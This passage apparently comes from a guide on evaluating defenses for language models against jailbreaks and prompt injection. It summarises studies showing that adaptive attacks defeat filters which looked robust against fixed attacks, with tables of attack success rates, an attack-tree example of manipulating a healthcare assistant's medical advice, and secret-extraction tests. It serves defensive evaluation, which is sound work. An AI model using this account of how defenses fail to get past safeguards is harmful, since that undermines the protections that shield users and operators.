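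An attack tree can help a team find such overlaps before it has a system to test. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) draws attack trees for a healthcare assistant. To manipulate medical advice by prompt injection, an attacker must first reach the model's prompts, for example through a stolen account, and then make the injection work. Nagaraja and Bahsi score how easy each step is on a standard scale for software flaws. An attacker can pick the easiest way in, so the access step gets the highest score among the alternatives. The attack needs both steps, so the whole path gets the lower of their two scores.

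| Defenses | Access | Injection | Whole path | Cost level of controls (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | |
| Secure one way in | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
| Secure every way in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails on prompts | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| Secure every way in and add human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

Guardrails alone achieve about three quarters of the largest reduction, possibly at a lower cost. Human approval adds nothing to the score once every way in is secure. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a useful warning against paying twice for the same protection, but the result follows from scoring an attack by the lower of its two steps' scores. If an attacker had an independent 50% chance at each step, the chance of completing both would be 25%, and making either step harder would always reduce that chance.

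Analysts assigned the scores by comparing each step with known software flaws, and four of the five routes to manipulating medical advice received the same overall score. The method is therefore of little use for ranking. It is better at showing where one control would block several routes, and a team can then measure success rates at those points.

### Attackers who adapt

Replaying a fixed set of attacks measures how a defense would have done against past attackers. Once the defense is in place, attackers will look for ways around it, so the value formula should use the attack success rate after they have adapted.

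*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but attacks tuned to each defense had success rates above 90% against most of them. The team had large computing budgets and help from human attackers, so these results are close to a worst case.

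Ma and colleagues used a much weaker attacker, which saw only whether each attempt worked and had six rounds to improve. The results for four of the defenses, on the older model GPT-4o mini, were:

| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard is the best of the four against the fixed attack but the second worst against the adaptive one. A team that relied on the fixed test would have picked a filter with nearly twice ProtectAI's adaptive ASR. Even the adaptive figures may be too low, since an attacker with more than six rounds might do better.

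The averages also depend on what users ask for. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out the task, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. A company whose customers mostly make the second kind of request should give those tasks more weight in its average.

He et al. found a similar gap on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. The success rate of the most successful attack against each defense, averaged across defenses, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of this gap comes from the choice of cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that were especially vulnerable. The small number of cases also limits what they can claim for their own defense, RETA, which kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%. If each attack had 40 cases, three successes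 would still be compatible with a true rate of 20%.

Changing the benchmark can expose similar weaknesses. *PIArena* (2026) found that defenses that worked on one set of tasks often failed on others.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence about a defense than a successful one. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defense for AI agents with an adaptive attack, but the attack got no feedback it could use to improve. The paper did not report the run as a sign of robustness, because it showed little about how the defense would fare against an attack that could adapt.

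The defenses that did best in the tests by Ma and colleagues mostly restrict what an agent may do, regardless of the text it reads. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output check written in ordinary program code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This success may not extend to jailbreaks, because a program can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognize harmful advice.

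### Testing only where the choice is open

More testing is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. A team can define an indifference zone, a range of gaps so small that it doesn't mind which option it picks. The statistician Robert Bechhofer introduced this idea in 1954. The team then needs only enough data to choose correctly when the gap is larger. For two categories with attack success rates near 25%, a 90% chance of correctly picking the one where attacks succeed more often takes about 1,540 goals in each if the gap is 2 points, but only 62 if the team is indifferent to gaps below 10 points.

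Successive elimination saves tests by dropping options along the way. The team runs a few tests on each option, calculates a range for each, and drops any option whose upper limit is below another's lower limit. It repeats this with the remaining options until only one is left or the differences between them are too small to matter. The ranges have to be wider than ordinary confidence intervals because the team checks them repeatedly.

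The options should be defenses ranked by value, not categories ranked by ASR. In the made-up example, eliminating categories by ASR would drop weapons almost immediately, even though the weapons classifier has the highest value.

Suppose the company has bought that classifier and can afford one more defense. It has tested 100 goals per category with and without each of the two filters. The 95% range for net value is roughly $34,000 to $106,000 for the phishing filter and $48,000 to $142,000 for the general filter. The company can rule out the copyright training without testing it, because its net value would be only $25,000 even if it stopped every copyright attack.

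Any further tests should therefore use phishing and malware goals, but they may not be worth running. The standard error of the difference between the two filters is at most about $30,000, so by the rule of 0.17 standard errors, choosing the general filter now has an expected regret of at most about $5,000 a year. If another round of testing costs more than it could save, the company should stop testing and buy the general filter.

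### When one failure is enough

For the most severe harms, a team can act on a single confirmed failure without estimating a rate. Suppose a developer allows a model to give usable instructions for a mass-casualty weapon at most once in a million attempts. If the model met this limit, a test of 1,000 attempts would find such a response at most 0.1% of the time. One confirmed failure is therefore strong evidence that the model is over the limit, even though 1,000 attempts are far too few to estimate the rate.

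The measured rate can also be irrelevant to the actual risk. A red team that finds one working prompt in 5,000 tries reports an ASR of 0.02%, but an attacker who copies that prompt from a forum may succeed most of the time. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a defense isn't robust if even one adaptive attack defeats it.

"Confirmed" should mean that someone who knows the subject has read the response and found that it gives real help. A large test nearly always produces a few false alarms from the judge, and without this check each one would set off an emergency response. The harm also has to be severe. One successful copyright request doesn't justify a new filter, and decisions about harms of that kind should follow the value formula.

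Fixing a single failure can take little effort, and waiting for a precise rate leaves a known failure unfixed. It is fair to object that fixing failures one at a time leaves most of the problem in place, because there will always be another prompt. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that pays people to report jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when a novice could afford them. It adds each one to the training data and updates its models every 24 hours.

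A single failure shows that the developer must act, but not which defense to choose. A patch may block only the exact words of the reported prompt, much as Maiorano's refusal filter missed most paraphrases. The developer should test the patch against attacks with new wordings and related goals. If those attacks still succeed, the developer needs a defense that doesn't depend on the request's wording.
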